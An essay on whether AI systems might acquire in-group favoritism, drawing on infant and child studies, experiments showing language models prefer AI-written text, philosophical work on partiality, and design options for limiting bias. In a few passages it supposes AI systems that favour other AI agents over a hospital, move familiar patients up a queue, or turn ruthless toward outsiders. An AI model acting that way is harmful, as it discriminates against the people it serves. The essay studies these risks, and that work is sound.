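A baby's sense of who is similar to it depends on things like speech and food. An AI has no mother tongue in the same sense and doesn't eat, so unless someone defines similarity for it, training will determine what counts as similar.

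If an AI took "like me" to mean like its makers, it would favor people who resemble the employees of a technology company, most of whom earn a good salary and live in a handful of cities. If it took the phrase to mean like its users, it would give less weight to people who never use it, including babies, many of the very poor, and anyone who dislikes AI. But the most literal meaning is other AIs, so in a dispute over computing power between a hospital and a group of AI agents, it would lean toward the agents.

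There is already some evidence about the literal reading. For example, language models go along most with a majority made up of fellow AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models also favor what other models write. Their design follows studies in which researchers sent employers the same job application under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same five models then saw pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

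People made the same kind of choice for the texts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the AI-written description.

| Item and writer | Language models choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
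| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is largest for products, and there is no gap for films that GPT-3.5 described. The human side of the comparison is weak because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues call this part preliminary.

The models may have noticed signs of quality that the people missed. In an earlier version of *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) say that language models could be "superhuman" shoppers, though they think it more likely that AI prose biases the models. They considered the result for papers inconclusive. People also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, and an abstract's style is some evidence of how well the paper is written. But an enthusiastic product description tells a buyer very little about the product.

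Even if models favor AI prose, its similarity to their own may not be the reason. The 2025 paper leaves open whether they favor AI prose as such or are reacting to signs of a human writer's race, class, gender or nationality, which AI prose tends to lack.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favored its own writing over that of the other four. He discloses that the answer matters to the company he runs, which measures how AI systems describe brands. After adjusting for how much the models liked each writer's text and how much each model liked AI text in general, he found that models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often. The 95% interval is about −1 to 5 points, so the true figure could be zero. A model chose its own text more often than every other model did in only 4 of 15 comparisons. GPT-3.5 and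 GPT-4, which come from the same company, did not favor each other's text either.

This is good evidence against a strong preference among models for their own writing, since Żatuchin calculates that the data had a 97% chance of revealing a 5-point preference. It applies only to these five models, none of them newer than 2024. Other studies he cites found that models favored the output of related models by 3 to 12 points. In another, labeling a text as the judge's own changed its score.

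Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for model-written text. He also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that was less surprising to them, regardless of who wrote it. That looks more like a preference for the familiar than for oneself. Familiarity is also the better-supported explanation of infants' preference for native speakers.

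None of these experiments measured how much weight a model gives to anyone's welfare. A model may recommend a toaster because of its description without giving any weight to the writer's welfare. But the human seller loses the sale either way. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people must pay for AI writing help to avoid discrimination by AI assistants. They also expect that the same bias could gradually push people out of the market if AI agents later trade on their own account with writing tools that people can't get.

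### Favoritism that nobody designed

A system can have an in-group preference even if nobody designed one into it. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models, up to GPT-4, by having them complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and using another program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that completed the bare phrases, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". Sentences that people had written on the web leaned the same way, by 68% and 70%, so the models probably learned the pattern from human text. The tone of a sentence is very different from the weight a system gives someone's welfare,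 and the "we" in these sentences usually meant a group of people, not AIs. Models trained further on human feedback tended to show less of the bias, though many still showed some. But when Hu and colleagues trained several models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" rose from 83% higher than after "We are" to 550% higher. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets and trained GPT-2 on the rest, its bias was about the same as before it had seen any tweets, or lower.

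## Which of these tendencies should be left out of an AI, and could they be?

Hu and colleagues' success in filtering the tweets suggests that designers can partly control a system's favoritism, but they still have to decide which kinds to remove. Hardly anyone would object to a mother who reads to her own son and not to the neighbor's, although she is being partial, just as an employer is when he hires people with his own accent, or a baby is when it reaches for the dog that robbed the other rabbit.

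The mother cares for family and friends, the employer favors strangers who resemble him, and the baby may approve of harm to someone who doesn't resemble her. The infant experiments concern only the last two tendencies. In principle, a designer could copy any one of the three without the others.

### Faults in a person and faults in an AI

Care for family and friends begins early, and most people consider it a virtue. *Children's inequality aversion in intergroup contexts* cites studies in which children shared more willingly with a sibling or friend than with an acquaintance or stranger. Favoring family and friends becomes a fault when someone holds a position of trust. For example, a mother who is the principal of her son's school should not give him a place in the orchestra that another child earned.

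An AI that serves many people is nearly always in the principal's position. A hospital's scheduling system has no family to favor, but it could become attached to the patients it has dealt with longest and move them up the queue, making new patients wait longer for no good reason.

Such a system may still take sides when that is its job. A lawyer argues for her client, and would have argued as hard for the other party if he had hired her instead. An AI could negotiate a user's rent in the same way. It would be loyal because of its role, whether or not the user resembled it or had been kind to it.

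Favoring strangers who are like us is harmless when we choose to spend our evenings with people who share our taste in music. It is a fault when we are deciding who gets something people need, such as a job or an apartment. It is worse in an AI because many copies of the AI make the same choice. A tenant turned down by one landlord because of her accent can try another, who may have different prejudices or none. If most landlords in the city screen applicants with the same AI, she will face the same prejudice at most of the places she applies.

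It is wrong for anyone to approve of harming people because they are different. We may feel some satisfaction when a bully gets into trouble, but that is a response to what he did, and the rabbit in the stolen-ball experiment had only liked a different food from the infant. Most people who wish harm on strangers never act on it, because they lack the power or fear the consequences. An AI that runs a water supply or a payments system may be able to cause such harm and may not fear the consequences.

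### Does it matter where an intuition came from?

Most people feel that they ought to put their own children before a stranger's. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that such feelings are poor evidence of what we ought to do, because we can explain them without supposing that they are right.

Singer starts from David Hume's observation that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, and his nephews more than his cousins. Hume could not say why. Singer's answer is that genes leading animals to favor relatives in proportion to their closeness are more likely to spread. Friendship and loyalty could have grown out of the exchange of favors, as when monkeys take turns picking parasites off each other. We have no similar evolutionary reason to care about people simply because they are human, since natural selection between whole species is too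 slow and rare to have much effect.

Singer also cites evidence from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who put people in a brain scanner and asked them about runaway trolleys. Most people would throw a switch that diverts a trolley from five people to one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered close-range violence, and found that the few who approved of pushing took longer to answer. Singer suggests that our ancestors could only hurt each other at close range, so we inherited a strong reaction to pushing someone but not to throwing a switch. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that would justify treating the two cases differently.

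*Fresh Air?* says Singer objects to rejecting a moral theory for conflicting with common intuitions, and mentions that later research led to a slight revision of Greene's conclusion. Singer's argument could still hold after that revision, because it depends mostly on the evolutionary explanation.

Singer argues that knowing the source of our intuitions gives us reason to respect them less. He does not think evolution shows what is right, and he regards reading a moral direction into it as an old mistake. His argument also covers intuitions that come from culture, such as the views on suicide that people keep after losing the religious beliefs behind them, so it doesn't matter for his purposes whether babies are born favoring their own kind or learn to.

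One reply is that the origin of a belief can't show that it is false. If a habitual liar tells a child that the stove is hot, it may still be hot. Hauskeller (2015), in *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, complains that ethicists increasingly present some scientific finding as proof that a common moral conviction is wrong or not worth keeping. Singer can answer that he claims only that a conviction lacks good evidence, which doesn't make it false. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* also points to Woodward and Allman's more favorable view of the emotions, on which our quick reactions are harmless short-cuts. On that view, an evolved reaction could be a fairly reliable guide in the situations that shaped it but a bad one elsewhere.

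The more serious reply is that the argument also counts against kindness. Evolution explains why a father gets up at night to comfort his own crying baby just as well as it explains why he ignores a stranger's. If an evolved origin discredits spite, it also discredits the sympathy that designers want to copy.

Singer thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one does not come from our evolutionary past, because we did not evolve a love of humanity in general. He compares it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He suggests that we grasp such things by reason.

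This answer is only partly convincing. We may know by reason that five of something bad is worse than one, but we also have to judge that a death is bad, which may owe a lot to evolved feelings. Singer admits that it is hard to say what a rational basis for a moral judgment would be, and calls his paper a sketch. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees no other way to avoid moral skepticism.

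Another objection is practical. Huss (2016), in *Evolution, intuitions, and institutions in the ethics of Peter Singer*, argues that moral intuition moves people to act in a way that reason alone cannot. That is a good reason not to talk parents out of their love for their children. This reason matters less for a machine whose designers can make it pursue a conclusion directly, but it would matter for one that got its motives from human-like drives, as Byrnes proposes.

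If Singer is right about the evidence, all three tendencies equally lose the support of our feelings, but that doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Each needs some other reason in its favor, and care for family and friends has the best ones.

### The defense of partiality

Bernard Williams's essay "Persons, Character and Morality" discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her because he has worked out that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams thought this man has had "one thought too many", because his wife might reasonably have hoped that he would save her because she was his wife. Williams also thought that people's deepest attachments give them their reason for going on living, so if morality always required them to set those attachments aside, they would have to give up what makes anything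 matter to them.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler tried to say how much partiality is permissible. He proposed that each person may give her own concerns more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view. She may choose the worse outcome as long as it is worse by no more than some multiple, M, of what she would lose by choosing the better one. Suppose M is 10, and a woman would lose 3 units of welfare by spending Sunday at a food bank because she would miss her daughter's concert. She may go to the concert if the people at the food bank would lose no more than 30 units. If they would lose 100, she has to help them.

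In later work, Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. Someone who saw no more reason to help me than to help anybody else would not be my friend. He extended this to communities people value belonging to, which comes closer to in-group preference. But membership in a community usually involves some shared history and commitments, and a baby has neither with a rabbit puppet that also likes crackers. His argument doesn't justify favoring strangers merely because they are similar, and it gives no support to enjoying harm to others.

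The argument also doesn't transfer easily to an AI. Williams and Scheffler wanted to protect people from a morality that would take over their lives. A system that allocates hospital beds has no personal life, so in Scheffler's terms it has nothing of its own to weigh against the patients' interests. If AI systems someday had lives of their own, the argument would apply to their private affairs, but still not to their work allocating beds.

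Williams defended a wider loyalty, to humanity as a whole, that a designer might want to copy. In "The Human Prejudice", he imagined benevolent and wiser aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought a human who weighed their case impartially would be missing the point, and that the right question to ask him would be which side he is on. Many people would like an AI to be on our side too, but Williams's argument depends on our being human. An AI that applied it, like one that followed the babies' rule, would side with the machines unless designers named humanity as the group.

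### Understanding partiality without sharing it

An AI can take people's partiality into account without sharing it, as with patients in Barcelona who want a doctor who speaks Catalan. A system planning a town's evacuation before a flood should put parents on the same bus as their children, because many parents sent off alone would turn back. It can do this while giving every family's safety equal weight.

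The distinction between understanding a bias and sharing it is harder to maintain when people's partiality concerns how others are treated. Suppose the system has to satisfy as many of the townspeople's wishes as it can. Most of them want to sit with their families, but some also want the newcomers on the last bus. A system that counts both kinds of wish will treat the newcomers badly without having any bias of its own. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference-based utilitarianism, would have left malicious preferences out of the total. This rule is reasonable, but the system would have to recognize malice, and people who want the newcomers on the last bus will usually give a practical reason, such as that the newcomers live farther away.

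### Did kindness and hostility evolve together?

If the unwanted tendencies are linked to the wanted ones, a designer who removes hostility might also remove kindness. The best-known argument for such a link in humans comes from a computer simulation in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), which was modeled on living conditions in the late Ice Age.

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups, each with 26 members in a generation. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them. They call the hostile people "parochial", which here means more than caring more about one's own group. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 shared by all 26 members, so her own share was less than 0.001. Only tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Within a group, therefore, a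 person did better by being neither altruistic nor hostile.

War changed this, because only the hostile altruists risked their lives when two groups fought, and groups with more of them tended to win. The winners' children then settled on the losers' land. Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In one state, about 85% of people were altruistic, about 85% were hostile, and three quarters of the encounters between groups were hostile. In the other, both figures were about 15%, and groups mostly got along. Choi and Bowles conclude that neither trait would have survived alone, but the two could have survived together.

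People in the peaceful state are tolerant but rarely help each other, which is discouraging. A designer who removed hostility from a system with human-like drives might fear the same result.

But the simulation doesn't link the two traits within a person. The children of a hostile altruist and a tolerant non-altruist were equally likely to be any of the four types, so tolerant altruists were born regularly. They died out because their altruism put them at a disadvantage and brought no military benefit. An engineer could build a tolerant altruist without subjecting it to the same competition. The model may explain why people have both traits, but it gives no reason to expect that removing one from a machine would remove the other.

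The link could return if something like war selected among AI systems. If armies or companies kept whichever systems won for their own side and discarded the rest, systems that cooperated with their allies and were ruthless with everyone else might spread, whatever their designers intended. This is speculative, and so is the account of how the link evolved in humans. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that they have shown only how a warlike tendency might have evolved if there is one.

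### One mechanism or two?

Kindness and hostility could also be linked because the same brain mechanism produces both. Byrnes suspects something like this, so he is unsure whether the rest of the friend-or-enemy circuit he proposes would work without the enemy setting.

The stolen-ball experiment fits this idea. Of the 48 babies who chose between the two dogs in its first part, 23 took the helper and 25 took the thief. Their choices depended on whether the rabbit that lost the ball shared their taste, and they showed no general preference for helpers.

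A simple rule would produce this. Suppose a baby judges an act by multiplying its effect on the rabbit (+1 for returning the ball, −1 for taking it) by her feeling about the rabbit (+1 if she likes it, −1 if she doesn't). The helper scores +1 when she likes the rabbit and −1 when she doesn't, and the thief scores the reverse. Her warmth toward helpers and her warmth toward thieves would then come from the same calculation, so removing the second would require some change to the first.

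A small change to the rule can remove the spite and keep the kindness. If the rule doesn't allow the infant's feeling about a rabbit to fall below zero, she will still like those who help her friends, and she won't care what happens to the other rabbits. If her feeling about every rabbit is at least slightly positive, she will like anyone who helps any of them. So even if one mechanism is responsible for both the spite and the kindness, a designer who writes the rule explicitly can separate them. This is much harder in a system that learned the rule in training, because the feeling about the rabbit may not be stored in a single place in the network that an engineer could find and adjust.

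The case that these tendencies can be cleanly separated rests partly on a distinction Liberman and colleagues draw between sorting people into groups and preferring some groups. They argue that the two emerge side by side in infancy but don't inevitably combine into prejudice. Their best evidence is that infants expect people who speak the same language to like the same foods. In their study, 11-month-olds from families that spoke only English expected this as readily of two Spanish speakers as of two English speakers. The babies were apparently using a category they didn't belong to, and didn't need to like or dislike anyone to use it.

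This supports the idea that a machine can understand groups without taking sides. It is weaker evidence on whether a machine that favors its own group can avoid disliking the others, because that would mean separating two preferences from each other, not a preference from a category. Pun and colleagues' finding that infants like speakers of a familiar language without disliking others is more relevant. If it is right, at least some babies favor one group without being hostile to others.

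### How children change

If children outgrow their favoritism, a designer might hope that a value learner would too. The studies of older children point in two directions.

Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, gave 229 Swiss children aged three to eight choices about sweets. In the sharing game, a child could either take two sweets and leave none for a partner, or take one and give the partner one. The partner was an unnamed child in a group photograph of either the deciding child's own playschool, kindergarten or school, or a different one.

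When the partner came from their own school, 8.7% of the three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 22% of the five- and six-year-olds and 45% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. When the partner came from elsewhere, sharing did not increase with age, and only 12% of the oldest children shared. Generosity and favoritism therefore appeared together. Fehr and colleagues connect this with the theory that the two evolved together, but many abilities develop between the ages of three and eight and may not depend on each other. Each child also had only one kind of partner, so the study can't show whether the most generous children were also the most biased.

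The children may also have been favoring friends rather than strangers like themselves. Many said, without being asked, that they knew the children in the photograph. A girl who gives a sweet to someone in her own class may be hoping it goes to her best friend. That would be care for friends, the most defensible of the three tendencies.

The youngest children may have been indifferent to their partners rather than spiteful. Fehr and colleagues classify children as spiteful if they gave the partner as little as possible in all three games, which 22% of the youngest did even with partners from their own school. In the sharing game, that meant keeping two sweets, which a merely selfish child would also do, and 91% of the youngest did so. In the other two games, the child got one sweet either way and chose whether the partner got one or none in one game, and one or two in the other. If the 91%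 had chosen at random in those two games, about 23% of the youngest children would have looked spiteful.

Punishment follows a different pattern. Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014), in *Development of in-group favoritism in children's third-party punishment of selfishness*, assigned six- and eight-year-olds to new blue and yellow groups and had them judge how one child had divided candy with another. According to Yale Daily News' *In group punishment emerges early* (2014), a child could accept an unfair division and take home one of her own Skittles, or reject it and have the Skittle thrown away. Six-year-olds were more likely to give up a Skittle when the selfish child was from the other group and the victim was from their own. Eight-year-olds also punished selfish members of their own group, and Harvard Gazette's *Fighting unfairness* (2014) describes them as more impartial.

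*Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) found that children punish unfairness in countries as different as Canada and India. It is less certain that they favor their own group when they punish. In *Children's Group Biases In Third-Party Punishment Are Guided By Norms-Focused Behaviors*, 124 children between six and 11 punished selfishness by members of their own group more than selfishness by outsiders, the opposite of what the six-year-olds in the earlier study did. But like those six-year-olds, they also punished more when the victim belonged to their own group.

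Children's ideas of who deserves punishment thus differed between the two studies, but in both they cared more about victims from their own group. *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation* similarly reports that children are impartial about fairness but biased in care. That could explain why favoritism in sharing grows while favoritism in punishment fades. A child learns that rules apply to everyone, and teachers enforce this, but nobody expects her to be equally fond of everyone. If so, a value learner that matured as children do would learn to apply its rules evenly but might still care more about some people than others.

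### Four options for a designer

A designer who doesn't want a parochial system can leave the preference out, limit it, rely on learning to remove it, or give the system something like an upbringing.

A designer who writes an AI's reward function can leave out a term that favors similar people. This works only if that preference is a separate term, and it won't be if the system picks up favoritism from human text or from the people it serves. Even without the term, another rule can act as a substitute, such as one that favors familiar people.

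Designers who leave out the preference for one's own group should still keep the concept of a group. Liberman and colleagues report that avoiding all discussion of race with children can fail to reduce prejudice and can even increase it. That finding is about children, but a system that can't tell which patients speak Hindi also can't detect that it has been giving them worse appointments. Engineers can check for such unequal treatment from outside the system by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in the person's group and seeing whether its decisions change.

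A designer could let an AI favor some people but never let it give anyone's welfare a negative weight, so that the system has no reason to welcome harm. A minimum of zero still permits complete indifference, so a positive minimum is better. If every weight must be between 0.5 and 1, the system will never take more than two units of welfare from one person to give one unit to another.

This limit requires weights that engineers can see and constrain, and a concern for something other than individual welfare can get around it. Suppose a system gives the welfare of two villages an equal weight of 1, but also dislikes inequality and subtracts 1.5 points for every unit of difference between them. If the richer village could gain 2 units without anyone losing out, the gain would add 2 points and the extra inequality would subtract 3, so the system would prevent it. The older children in Fehr's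 study did something similar. Four out of five seven- and eight-year-olds preferred a partner from their own school to get one sweet instead of two, though their own share was the same either way. A designer who wants a strict limit has to apply it to the total effect of helping someone, and may have to give up some concern for equality.

Letting learning override the tendency requires the least from the designer at the start. The system can begin with human-like preferences, provided that it treats its weights as uncertain and doesn't let them determine whom it learns from. Choi and Bowles cite ample evidence that teaching, chance experience and other parts of socialization can redirect or even override human parochialism.

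But a system that people have taught to stop disliking one group may learn to dislike another from the next people it talks to. It may also have less time to improve before its biases do serious harm. When a six-year-old punishes the yellow team unfairly, they lose a few Skittles, and she has years to improve before she has a job, whereas a value learner might start screening tenants on its first day.

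One option is to give the AI an upbringing, in which the designer chooses what it learns, from whom and in what order. Turing's plan to educate a child machine was an early version of this. Research on children suggests some of what to teach. Liberman and colleagues recommend talking about individuals ("this boy likes trains") more than groups ("boys like trains"), because general statements teach children that the group is important. They also report that meeting people who contradict a stereotype is among the most effective ways to weaken implicit bias in adults and children.

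These methods work on human beings, who already have needs and dispositions that the methods can draw on. *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children*, for example, reports this effect in an experiment on sharing between arbitrary groups. A child may become more generous to outsiders once she feels secure in her own group. A machine with no need to belong would gain nothing from that security, and a designer who gave it the need would also be giving it a group to be loyal to. Educators also have biases, which they may teach without noticing.

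These options can be combined, and they fail in different ways. Leaving the preference out of the reward function doesn't prevent the system from learning it, so a minimum weight is a sensible backstop where engineers can impose one. Learning and upbringing can correct the designer's mistakes, but relying on them alone is risky because the system may already have power over people while it is still learning whom to care about. It is hard to see any reason to start with a tendency to approve of harm and hope to train it away.
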